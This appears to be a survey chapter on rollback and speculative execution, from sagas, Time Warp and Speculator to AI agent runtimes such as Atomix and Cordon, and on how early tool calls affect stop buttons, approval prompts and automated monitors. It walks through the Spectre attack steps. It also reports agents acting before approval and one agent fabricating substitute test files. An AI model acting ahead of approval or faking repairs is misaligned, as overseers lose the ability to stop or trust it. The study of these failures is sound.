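Others can also see the intermediate results and act on them, so simply restoring old values is unsafe. Suppose a shop has 10 lamps in stock. One saga adds a delivery of 5, making 15, and another customer's order takes 3, leaving 12. The delivery then turns out to be for a different shop. Restoring the old value of 10 would erase the customer's order, while subtracting 5 gives the right answer, 7. Gray describes the same method for long transactions. It works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order, so it would not work for two edits to the same sentence. Gray adds that no one knows how far it can be extended.

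### Time Warp

In a distributed system, processes run on separate computers and exchange messages, which can arrive late or out of order. *Virtual Time* (Jefferson, 1985) presents a method called Time Warp for keeping the processes consistent. Its main use is in simulations, where every message carries the simulated time at which the receiver must handle it.

A process cannot detect whether a message with an earlier timestamp is still on its way. It handles the messages it has in timestamp order, without waiting, and saves its state from time to time. For every message it sends, it also keeps a negative copy called an antimessage.

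Suppose a simulated warehouse starts with 10 lamps. While it is handling an order timestamped 50, a delayed order timestamped 30 arrives for 3 lamps.

| Simulated time | Order | What the warehouse did at first | What it does after the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 lamps | Ships 4, leaving 6 | Nothing new, because this result stands |
| 30 | 3 lamps | The order had not arrived | Ships 3, leaving 3 |
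| 40 | 5 lamps | Ships 5, leaving 1, and tells the truck to load them | Runs short, and asks the supplier for more |
| 50 | 3 lamps | Runs short, and asks the supplier for more | Ships 3, leaving 0, and tells the truck to load them |

The warehouse goes from one version to the other in three steps:

1. It restores the last state it saved before time 30, with 6 lamps in stock, and sets its clock to 30.
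2. It sends the antimessages for everything it sent between times 30 and 50. One goes to the truck and one to the supplier.
3. It handles the orders for times 30, 40 and 50 again, in that order.

An antimessage's effect depends on whether its receiver has already received and processed the original message. If the truck has received the instruction to load 5 lamps but has not yet processed it, the message and antimessage delete each other. If the truck has already loaded the lamps, it has to roll back as well and send antimessages for any messages it sent as a result. If the antimessage arrives first, it is held until the original arrives and then cancels it.

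Rollbacks can spread through the whole system this way, but no process has to go back further than time 30, because a message always takes effect later in simulated time than the event that sent it.

Jefferson argues that the discarded work wastes nothing, since the process would otherwise have spent the same time waiting. This is reasonable for a computer that would have been idle, but less so for an agent, because the tokens it uses on a wrong guess cost money.

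### Why printing and paying have to wait

The warehouse can use an antimessage to cancel a message to a simulated truck, but not to cancel a printed invoice. If it had printed one for the 5 lamps at time 40, the late order would have made that invoice wrong.

Jefferson's solution is a quantity called global virtual time, or GVT:

$$\text{GVT} = \min\Big(\min_{p}\ \text{clock}_p,\ \min_{m}\ \text{send}_m\Big)$$

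Here clock_p is the simulated time that process p has reached, and send_m is the simulated time at which a process sent message m, where m is any message that no process has handled yet. If the warehouse is at time 50, the truck at 45 and the supplier at 70, and the customer sent the delayed order at time 25, GVT is 25.

Individual clocks can jump backwards, but GVT never decreases, and no process can roll back to a time before it. The system can therefore print the invoice for time 40 once GVT has passed 40. It also uses GVT to decide when to delete old saved states and when to report an error. Until GVT passes the time of a crash, the crashed process might still roll back to an earlier point and avoid the crash.

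Before a system releases output to a recipient that can't be rolled back, it has to be sure it will never need to take the output back. Computer scientists call this the output-commit problem. The other systems described so far meet this condition by waiting, but sagas don't meet it, because each step takes effect at once and may need compensation later.

| System | Output | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
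| Processor | A write to memory | All earlier instructions have finished |
| Optimistic database | The answer to a query | Validation |
| Gray's transactions | Cash from a machine | Commit |
| Time Warp | A printed invoice | GVT passes the time of the print command |

If an output is ready at time t_ready and depends on a set of guesses D, the earliest safe time to release it is

$$\max\Big(t_{\text{ready}},\ \max_{g \in D}\, t_g\Big)$$

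where t_g is the time at which the system confirms guess g. Suppose a tool takes ten seconds and an agent needs three more to write its answer. By guessing the tool's result, the agent can finish the answer early and show it after ten seconds instead of 13. However good the guess, it can't safely show the answer any sooner.

Cloud services face the same problem when they save their work to disk in case of a crash. *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (2024) describes services that continue before their work is saved. In tests that included a travel reservation system, this cut delays by up to a factor of ten.

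### Speculator

To hold back the right outputs, a system has to track which guesses each one depends on. GVT is crude because it makes every output wait for the slowest process, even when the output doesn't depend on that process. Nightingale, Chen and Flinn built a more precise method, called Speculator, into the Linux operating system (*Speculative Execution in a Distributed File System*, 2005).

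Speculator was designed to speed up access to files that several computers share through a server. Before a program opens a file, its computer normally checks with the server whether the local copy is still current, and waits for the reply. With Speculator, the computer saves the program's state in a checkpoint and lets the program continue as if the copy were current. If the server's reply shows that the file has changed, the program goes back to the checkpoint.

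While the guess is open, the program may write to other files or send signals to other programs. Speculator keeps a list of open guesses for each program and each object it tracks. If D(P) is the list for program P and D(X) is the list for file X, the lists change as follows:

- When P changes X, D(X) becomes D(X) ∪ D(P).
- When P learns something about X, D(P) becomes D(P) ∪ D(X).

The symbol ∪ means Speculator combines the two lists. Writing to a file usually also reveals something about it, such as whether the write was allowed, so most writes update both lists.

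In Nightingale and colleagues' example, one program is relying on guess 1 and another on guess 2:

| Event | First program depends on | Shared file depends on | Second program depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Nothing | 2 |
| First program writes to the file | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second program writes to the file | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

If guess 1 fails, Speculator restores the first program and removes both writes from the file. The second program returns to the point just before its own write, because incorrect data in the file may have affected its later work. It keeps its earlier work, which depended only on guess 2.

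Speculator buffers anything a program sends to the screen or the network until the guesses behind it have succeeded. If a program tries to do something that Speculator can't undo or delay, such as restarting the computer, Speculator pauses the program until its guesses have been settled. The researchers began by blocking every request to the operating system, then allowed each kind once they had worked out how to make it safe. Some requests that seem harmless needed care, such as reading from certain connections between programs, which removes the data.

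Changes to the server's files need another safeguard because other computers can see them. Each change request lists the guesses it depends on, and the server refuses the request if any of them has failed. This keeps wrong guesses from spreading to other computers, so only the computer that made them has to roll back.

On a local network, Speculator halved the time needed to unpack, build and delete a large program. With a 30-millisecond delay to and from the server, it made the same work 14 times as fast. Checkpointing a small program took 0.052 milliseconds, much less time than an exchange with the server, even on a local network.

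Rollbacks had little effect on these results. In one test, every local copy was out of date before the build started. There were 362 rollbacks, but 98.6% of guesses (25,831) still succeeded, partly because one rollback often corrected several files. On the local network, the build was still 31% faster than without speculation. Predictors of an agent's next tool call are usually right far less often, so rollbacks will probably slow agents down more.

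### Physical actions and apologies

Deferring an action until commit works only if the rest of the job can go on without it. A bank can update an account before handing out the cash, but a factory that has to drill a hole before it can fit a bolt can't leave the drilling until the end. Gray uses drilling as an example in The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), because no one can un-drill a hole. A fired missile is another example, because the closest thing to an abort is to destroy it in flight. After an action like these, a system can at best run a new transaction that reverses as much of the effect as possible.

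Helland and Campbell (2009), in *Building on Quicksand*, consider a server that confirms a customer's request before its backup has a copy. This makes the response faster, but if the server fails before copying the request, the backup takes over with no record of it. Some businesses accept from the start that they will probably, but not certainly, keep the promises they make this way.

*Building on Quicksand* describes this way of working as a matter of memories, guesses and apologies. In examples from a 2015 summary of the paper, a bank might clear a cheque for less than $10,000 using local information, but check larger ones against all its copies of the account. A bookshop can promise a Harry Potter book without being certain of its stock, because it can get another copy, but it has to be certain before it promises a Gutenberg Bible.

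The bank can set a sensible limit by the same reasoning used to set the threshold for an agent's early actions. Checking is worthwhile when it costs less than the average loss it prevents.

Grinev (2010) explains in *Be ready to apologize to your customers* that Helland and Campbell see overbooked flights and bounced cheques as a normal part of business. But an airline that overbooks has decided in advance what it will offer a passenger who loses a seat. An apology is a weaker remedy when the person harmed never agreed to the risk.

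### Cascading rollbacks

Once others have acted on a provisional result, undoing it can mean undoing their work too. Gray discusses an early proposal to record which transactions had used each value, so that a correction could reach all of them. Graham Wood of the University of Newcastle showed that the information needed grows exponentially.

Later designs keep cascades small by limiting where provisional work is visible. A database hides it from other transactions, and Speculator keeps it on the computer. Nightingale and colleagues still had to let programs see the disk's provisional count of free space without recording a dependency on it. Every program that saves a file changes that count, so strict tracking would soon have made almost every program depend on every guess. They accepted this exception because small errors in the count rarely matter.

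### Spectre

A rollback restores only what its designers regarded as part of the system's state. Kocher and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed that processors left something out. One form of the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker repeatedly runs a piece of the victim's code that checks whether a position is inside a list before reading it. The positions are all valid, so the processor learns to predict that the check will succeed.
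2. The attacker then asks for a position outside the list, where the victim's memory contains a secret, such as one character of a password.
3. Before the check has finished, the processor reads the secret and uses its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results of both reads.
5. A copy of the chosen place remains in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fastest one reveals the secret.

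The processor had restored its registers and never changed the victim's memory, so the rollback was complete by its designers' definition, even though the undone work had left traces. An agent's abandoned calls leave similar traces in the logs of outside services.

### What carries over to language-model agents

These techniques depend on four things that agents have only in part: exact matching, deterministic replay, full control of the state and known inverses.

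A processor can tell whether a prediction was right by checking which way the branch went, and Speculator's server can compare version numbers. A harness can compare two tool calls or results character by character. This is safe but wasteful, since it treats searches for "Paris weather" and "weather in Paris" as different even though either would do. Accepting near matches would require a model to judge them, and the model could be wrong.

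An agent that guesses what the user wants may have nothing to check the guess against. The user can always think of another correction, so there is no equivalent of GVT, which guarantees that no message with an earlier timestamp will arrive. Voice agents instead take a period of silence to mean that the user has finished, but this is also a guess. Asking the user to confirm gives better evidence but uses up the time the agent was trying to save.

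Time Warp also requires a process to do the same thing again if it receives the same messages in the same order. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so if a user changes a flight and the agent replans the trip, it might pick a different hotel for no reason. The harness can prevent this by recording the model's outputs and reusing those whose inputs have not changed. Speculator does not need determinism, because it accepts whatever the program does after a rollback. This is also enough for an agent if nobody has relied on the discarded version.

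Agents differ most in how much of the state they control. Everything a program does to the outside world passes through the operating system, which is why Speculator can track it. The same is true of a coding agent's commands in a sandbox, so checkpoints and dependency lists should work well there. An agent that books hotels works with records that belong to other companies. Nightingale and colleagues could change their file server to check each guess, but an agent's builder can't make a hotel do the same. The harness can still follow Speculator's example by blocking early use of all tools by default and allowing it only for those whose effects it can contain.

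A database can undo a change by restoring the old value from its log, regardless of what the change means. For most tools, someone has to write the inverse action, which may need details that exist only after the original action, such as a booking number. Gray suggested that each step of a long transaction should return its own compensating action with these details filled in, and tool makers could do the same.

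Gray also requires that repeating an undo does no harm, so that a system that crashes partway through an undo can safely start it again. If an agent loses its connection just after requesting a refund, it can't tell whether the refund went through. It can safely send the request again only if the payment service recognises the second request as a repeat of the first.

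## Delaying and reversing the actions of AI agents

Recent agent runtimes apply these techniques to tool calls. These runtimes sit between the harness and the tools, where they can hold back an action or record how to reverse it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that pursue several plans at once. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks a whole task before any of its effects become final.

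### How Atomix decides when an action is safe

An agent can save time by trying several plans at once and keeping the best one. The harness then has to determine when to make a plan's effects final, since a slower plan may still turn out better.

Atomix tags each tool call with a number, called an epoch, that marks its place in the run, and groups related calls into a transaction. For each resource, such as a file or a mailbox, it also keeps a number called a frontier. The harness raises the frontier to e once every call up to epoch e that could affect the resource has finished. A transaction with epoch e can commit when

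$$f_r \ge e \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that it touches}$$

where f_r is the frontier of resource r. In Time Warp, one slow process delays every output in the system. Under Atomix's rule, a transaction waits only for earlier work on the same resources, so a slow hotel booking doesn't delay a change to an unrelated file.

Before the commit, Atomix handles calls differently depending on the tool. For each kind of tool, a developer writes an adapter, a small program that specifies which resources a call touches, how to compensate for the call and how to recognise a repeat of it.

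| Kind of effect | Example | Before the commit | If the transaction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix can hold it | Saving a file | Stays in a buffer | Atomix discards it |
| Immediate but reversible | Reserving a refundable room | Takes effect at once | Atomix runs the cancellation |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail | Waits for the commit or for a person's approval | Atomix never sends it |

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for at most $900 and to e-mail the itinerary to Daniel. The agent tries two plans at once, much as in an example from Mohammadi and colleagues.

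| Event | What Atomix does |
|---|---|
| Plan 1 reserves a flight and a hotel | Lets both requests through and records how to cancel them |
| Plan 1 writes an itinerary and an e-mail to Daniel | Holds both |
| Plan 1 finishes first, at $980 | Refuses to commit it, because plan 2 is still dealing with the airline and the hotel |
| Plan 2 finishes at $840 | Holds its itinerary and e-mail too |
| The harness chooses plan 2 | Discards plan 1's itinerary and e-mail, then cancels its hotel and its flight |
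| The harness raises the frontiers | Commits plan 2, and Daniel receives one e-mail |

If a cancellation fails, Atomix tries up to three times, waiting longer each time, and then logs the problem for a person to resolve. The user may be paying for two rooms until someone resolves it.

The method relies on the harness to raise each frontier at the right time. If the harness raises one too early, Daniel could get the itinerary for a trip that the agent is about to cancel. If plan 1 hangs and the harness never raises the frontier, plan 2 waits forever, so the harness needs a time limit. Atomix doesn't solve the problem of acting on half a sentence, because no frontier can show that a user has finished correcting a request.

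### Atomix under injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with three simpler versions on 30 tasks each from WebArena, OSWorld (tasks in desktop programs) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop). They made 30% of tool calls fail at random.

| Version | WebArena | OSWorld | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57.2% | 37.0% | 53.5% |
| Saved snapshots, with retries | 53.2% | 37.1% | 41.0% |
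| Compensation, without retries | 7.8% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| No protection | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Only the versions that automatically retried failed calls did well. If 30% of calls fail, all ten calls in a sequence succeed just 2.8% of the time without retries, but 92% of the time if the runtime can retry each call up to three times. In a simulated test, a version that retried calls but ignored the frontiers completed 93% of tasks, compared with 90% for full Atomix.

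The fault rate is also unusually high. Mohammadi and colleagues put typical rates at 1% to 10%. In a small test with a 5% fault rate, Atomix completed six of ten WebArena tasks and the unprotected version completed none. An ordinary harness that retried failed calls would probably have done better than the unprotected version.

The frontiers made more difference to what other plans could see. In a simulated data store with 2 to 16 plans running at once, Atomix never let other plans see changes from losing plans. All three simpler versions did at some point in every run, although they had undone the changes by the end. When several agents updated the same counter, only Atomix produced the right total every time, and the versions without frontiers were always wrong.

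For irreversible actions, the researchers ran 600 simulated tasks per version, each with two e-mails to send.

| Version | E-mails that went out without a hold |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Compensation, without frontiers | 0 |
| No protection | 1,200 |
| Saved snapshots, with retries | 1,351 |

The snapshot version restored its own state after a fault and then sent 151 messages a second time. The version without frontiers leaked no messages, so the protection came from holding them. The count of 151 appears to include every e-mail that bypassed the hold, even in runs that succeeded, so it overstates how many were wrong.

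Atomix's bookkeeping takes 7.7 microseconds per step, compared with 0.8 for the unprotected version. This excludes the time a finished plan spends waiting for a slower one, which could be many seconds. The prototype also keeps its list of completed calls only in memory, so after a crash it could book the same flight twice.

### How Cordon checks a whole task

Cordon is meant to catch harm that no single tool call reveals. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating an outage reads some logs, summarises them and prepares a message to the technical team. Each step is normal, but the logs contain a secret access key, and the message may pass it on.

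Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction, even if it takes many turns:

1. The harness passes every tool call to Cordon before running it.
2. Cordon labels each result. When a later step uses that result, it records the link, so it can trace a message back to the files behind it.
3. Changes to files go into a private copy. The agent can read its own changes there, but nothing outside the task can.
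4. Messages, purchases and other outward actions wait in an outbox.
5. At the end, Cordon checks the links, the permissions, the changed files and the outbox together.
6. If the check succeeds, Cordon publishes the files and releases the outbox. If it fails, Cordon discards both.

In the trip example, suppose the agent reads the user's passport details because the airline needs them, then mistakenly copies them into the itinerary.

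| Stage | What Cordon does |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the passport file and searches for flights | Runs both and marks the passport details as sensitive |
| The agent writes the itinerary | Saves it in the private copy, with a link to the passport file |
| The agent books the flight and hotel and e-mails the itinerary | Puts all three requests in the outbox |
| Cordon checks the task | Finds that the e-mail would send passport details to Daniel, who has no permission to see them |
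| The check fails | Discards the itinerary and all three requests |
| The agent tries again without the passport details | Approves the new version and releases the requests |

Cordon has nothing to cancel after the failed check, because no request has left the computer, whereas Atomix would already have made real reservations. However, while the bookings are in the outbox, the agent has no confirmation numbers to put in the itinerary, and the last room may sell. In practice, the agent would have to commit the bookings first and send the e-mail in a second transaction.

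Cordon can publish all the file changes together, but it can't do the same with requests to separate companies. If the airline accepts its booking and the hotel then turns out to be full, Cordon can only record what happened and leave a compensating action to reverse the flight booking. The e-mail should therefore go out last.

After a lost connection, a retry can repeat a payment that has already gone through. *UndoBench* (2026) includes this case among the 36 workflows and 36 faults it uses to test how agents recover. After a crash, Cordon resends a request that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the request for follow-up.

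### Cordon's results

Chen and colleagues wrote 45 workflows in which an agent does something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. With no protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Safeguards modelled on existing products stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new kind.

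A test of Cordon's recovery ran 15 trials using five scripted failures rather than random faults. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. Resetting the project with Git and deleting new files worked in 12 of the 15 trials. It failed in the other three because Git doesn't record every file permission.

The average risky task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, it took 31.4 seconds when the user approved every risky action and 23.6 seconds when the user rejected them, because a rejection ended the task early. Cordon's own work accounted for 22% to 23% of the time, not counting the wait for approval. On ordinary tasks, success rates were about the same with and without Cordon, at 90.0% and 87.5% on part of τ-bench and 100% for both on part of Terminal-Bench.

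Cordon can protect only what passes through it. If a plugin changes something in a way that Cordon can't observe, Cordon either blocks the plugin or logs that the change is outside its control. The prototype also copies the project's files before each command, so commands start more slowly in large projects.

### Going back after a failure

Atomix and Cordon both need a description of each tool. A simpler method is to let the agent work freely on an isolated computer and return the computer to an earlier state if something goes wrong.

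A full rollback has to restore both the files and the memory of any running programs. If it restores only the files, a program may keep using file contents that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that saves both together. A typical step in the paper's tests changed 12.2% of the program memory and 0.005% of the files, so the sandbox saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the latest layer of changes and starts an empty layer on top, so it can go back by switching layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy that shares memory with the original until one of them changes.

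| Sandbox | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |

DeltaBox saves while the agent waits for the model, so saving adds no delay. When an agent repaired software by trying many alternatives, saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the older systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox. These figures measure speed rather than success, but they suggest that wrong guesses inside a sandbox could become very quick to undo.

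In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide when to go back. Their system saves the agent's context and the project's files at every call to the model. When the agent is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note. Results from before that point come from a log, so the harness doesn't repeat any requests it had already sent to outside services.

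AgentRewind was tested on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. After every attempt, the agent is told only the first requirement it has not met.

| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
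| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, the difference between AgentRewind and restarting could be due to chance. The failures here were the agents' own mistakes, not injected faults. Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time or tokens, so the success rates don't reflect how much of either the extra attempts used.

Two systems from 2025, SagaLLM and STRATUS, also use reversal. SagaLLM applies sagas to plans that several agents carry out together. It combines automatic compensation with saved checkpoints and separate agents that check the work, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks. The survey notes that this approach assumes a compensation exists. STRATUS is for agents that operate cloud services. Its "transactional no-regression" rule is meant to keep an agent's changes from leaving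 a service worse off. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares this rule to a rollback mechanism.

### Keeping the lesson without the stale belief

After a rollback, an agent may still rely on information that was true only in the abandoned attempt. Zhuang and colleagues tested this by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time.

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
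| Context and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| Context and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| Context only, with a note | 43.9% |

An agent that never went back completed 62.2%, so a partial rollback can be worse than none. When the system restored only the context, the agent continued as if the files had been restored too, but they still contained the later changes. Without a note, the agent could repeat the mistake that had made it go back.

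Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, propose a way to choose what the agent should remember. Their system, RIR, keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure. It deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored checkpoint. Suppose the agent in the trip example has cancelled plan 1:

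| What the agent learned during plan 1 | What it should do after the rollback |
|---|---|
| The airline charges $60 for a suitcase | Keep it |
| The hotel had two rooms left | Check it again |
| The user has a seat on the morning flight | Drop it |
| Plan 1 failed because it cost $980 | Keep it as a record of that attempt |

In RIR, a model reviews the run whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every four to eight steps, so RIR doesn't rely on the agent to notice that it is stuck. If the review finds that the run has gone wrong, RIR chooses the latest checkpoint before the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible.

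On ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V3 completed 76.8% of tasks with RIR, 70.5% when it kept the lessons without going back, and 69.4% when it went back without the lessons. An ordinary agent that did neither completed 67.9%. RIR needed about ten extra model calls per task. Across three models and three benchmarks, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative, although one model did slightly better on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools, by reflecting on its mistakes without going back. A language model decides which facts are still valid, so it may keep some that are outdated.

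Returning to a checkpoint can also make an agent forget actions that still have effects in outside services. Suppose it reserves a hotel room and then returns to a checkpoint from before the reservation. Its restored context doesn't mention the room, but the hotel is still holding it, so the agent may reserve another. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that an agent can duplicate irreversible effects in this way unless the system records those effects and reuses the recorded results. The system has to keep this record outside the checkpoint, or the rollback would erase it too.

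### Effects beyond the agent's computer

None of the snapshot systems can undo a change made on another company's servers. Dong and colleagues say that DeltaBox does not reverse remote changes, and that operations such as writing to an outside database require delaying the output, running a compensating action, or using transactions that the service itself provides. AgentRewind restores only the project's files.

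A compensation can fail for reasons that retrying won't fix. Atomix's three attempts are usually enough for a brief network fault, but they won't help if the hotel's free cancellation period has ended. The harness can reduce this risk by checking the cancellation terms before it reserves the room, and by treating the reservation as irreversible if the deadline is too close.

If nobody has written a compensation in advance, the model may invent one. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks, an agent was repairing a library for astronomical images and had to leave six deliberately damaged test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six with valid images. The agent then created new damaged files. The library rejected these as it had the originals, but their contents were different, so the agent failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake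 but restored the original files and completed the task.

The invented repair seemed to work because the replacements behaved like the originals. An agent trying to reverse a mistaken payment could make a similar error by sending the same amount back from a different account. The recipient's balance would be right, but the records at both ends would be wrong.

Other people may also act on a change before the agent reverses it. While plan 1 is holding the last room in a hotel, another traveller may find the hotel full and book elsewhere. Cancelling plan 1 frees the room but doesn't bring the traveller back. Atomix's frontiers control the order only of agents that use Atomix, and the hotel's other customers don't use it. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that immediate effects can be visible for a time, even when later compensation works perfectly.

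Reversing outside effects is also rare in the research literature. Ding and colleagues examined 435 works and found that 27, or 6%, had any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct an agent's own memory and systems that compensate for an unfinished series of steps. Ding and colleagues say that undoing an effect on the outside world is rarer still but give no separate number. Their sample concentrates on agents with lasting memory, so it may not represent agent software in general. Interest is growing, though. None of the works from before 2025 had rollback, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026.

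### Simulated tools and live services

None of these experiments measured recovery with a live airline, hotel or bank. Atomix's main tests used working websites and desktop programs set up for research, and a simulated shop. Its tests of e-mails, parallel plans and shared counters were simulations. Chen and colleagues ran Cordon inside a commercial agent product, but with workflows they had written themselves. AgentRewind and DeltaBox worked on files in controlled environments, and two of RIR's three benchmarks were simulated worlds. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It found only one study of agent applications in production.

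Task success is also a poor measure of how well a system cleans up outside effects. In Atomix's WebArena tests, the snapshot version restored the browser but not the website's server, so an order the agent placed by mistake would have stayed on the server after the rollback. The snapshot version still completed 53.2% of the tasks, compared with 57.2% for Atomix, a difference that could be due to chance.

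## What early action does to approval, monitoring and stopping

An overseer is a person or program that can block an agent's actions. To prevent harm, the overseer has to see what the agent is about to do, judge it, and get a stop command to the harness before the commit point. An agent that acts early leaves less time for this, unless the harness holds the action.

### The time an overseer has

Suppose an action becomes visible at time v and commits at time c, and the overseer needs time r to judge it and stop it. The overseer can block the action only if

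$$c - v \ge r$$

A user says "Send the report to Dana... no, to Daniel", but the agent is about to send it to Dana. The e-mail leaves 0.4 seconds after the model finishes writing the call to the mail tool. The user needs two seconds to notice the wrong name and press a stop button. The table compares an agent that works in strict order but misses the correction with one that acts before hearing it. Times are illustrative and are measured in seconds from the end of the word "Daniel".

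| Event | Strict order | Acting early |
|---|---|---|
| "Dana" first appears on the screen | 1.0, in the model's reasoning | −0.9, when the call closes |
| The model closes the mail call | 4.8 | −0.9 |
| The e-mail leaves | 5.2 | −0.5 |
| The user's stop takes effect | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Outcome | Stopped with 2.2 s to spare | Stopped 1.6 s too late |

The agent that acts early sends the e-mail while the user is still saying "no, to Daniel".

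The agent that works in strict order is easier to stop only because the harness displays its reasoning to the user as it works. If the screen shows nothing until the call is complete, the stop takes effect at 6.8 seconds, which is also 1.6 seconds too late.

The harness can also show a call while the model is writing it. This helps little when the call is short. But if the call gives the recipient's name before a 500-token message, and the model writes 50 tokens a second, the name appears about ten seconds before the call is complete.

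### What a stop button can prevent

Pressing stop halts the model's output, but it doesn't reverse what the tools have already done. Pan's *The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* describes a user who watches an agent's reasoning and realises it has misread the request. The user presses stop half a second too late, after the agent has sent an e-mail, filed a ticket and started installing new software on a live system.

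Pan blames designers for assuming, from their experience with other streaming interfaces, that output which appears gradually can also be withdrawn gradually. One team builds the display and another builds the tool calls, and neither decides what "stop" should mean after a tool has run.

With longer gaps between the actions, the same button would have prevented some of the harm. Suppose the user first sees the problem when the e-mail call closes, and presses stop two seconds later:

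| Action | Takes effect after | Result of the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Send an e-mail | 0.4 s | Too late, so the user can only send a correction |
| File a ticket | 1.5 s | Too late, but someone can close the ticket |
| Install the software | 3.0 s | Prevented |

A stop button mainly protects against what an agent has yet to do, which can be most of a run. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic found that the median turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who stops one of those long turns in its second minute prevents nearly all of its work.

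To make the button work for the e-mail, the harness has to hold the message for at least another 1.6 seconds. If two seconds is the user's median reaction time, that hold would still be too short half the time, and a five-second hold would be safer. The agent can keep working during the hold if no later step depends on the message.

Stopping an agent between linked actions can also cause harm, for example if it has deleted an old backup but not yet created the new one. The harness needs a rule for such pairs, such as creating the new backup before deleting the old one.

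### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt holds an action until the user responds, whereas a stop button lets it go ahead if the user does nothing. The user's reaction time therefore doesn't matter with an approval prompt, provided the software enforces the wait. In the Antigravity report, the agent asked for permission and edited the file in the same turn, without waiting for an answer.

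If a harness asks for approval of every speculative call and only one in four turns out to be needed, the user sees four prompts for each action the agent needs. It is better to ask only when the agent has settled on a call. The harness should also tie each approval to the call's exact arguments. If a user approves a message to Dana and the model then changes the attachment, the approval shouldn't cover the new version.

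Users also accept 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

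Auto mode, in which a program reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught 143, including only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have caught 943, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts wear people down, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past auto mode. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results, particularly for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

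Many users had already stopped approving each action before auto mode became the default in August 2026. In its February study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

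Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. That seems reasonable for an agent that edits files in strict order. But these users now rely on reacting in time instead of making the agent wait, and early action weakens that kind of oversight much more. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. The study doesn't report how often the interruption came before the action it was meant to prevent.

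### Approving a staged set of changes

A harness can instead let the agent finish, keep its changes private, and ask for approval once. GitLab's *UX Proposal* describes this for a platform where teams store code and track problems, which it calls issues. GitLab presents it as a long-term idea, not a planned feature. It would work as follows:

1. The user starts the agent, which runs without approval prompts.
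2. The agent reads real data, but the platform stages everything it writes.
3. The user receives a list of proposed changes. In GitLab's example, the list contains a comment on one issue, a new issue, and an edit that adds 14 lines of code and removes three.
4. The user approves all of the changes, some of them or none.
5. The platform applies the approved changes together. Only then does it notify other people and trigger other programs.

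GitLab argues that requesting approval before a run means people must consent before they know what the agent will produce. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They seem to examine plans more closely, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

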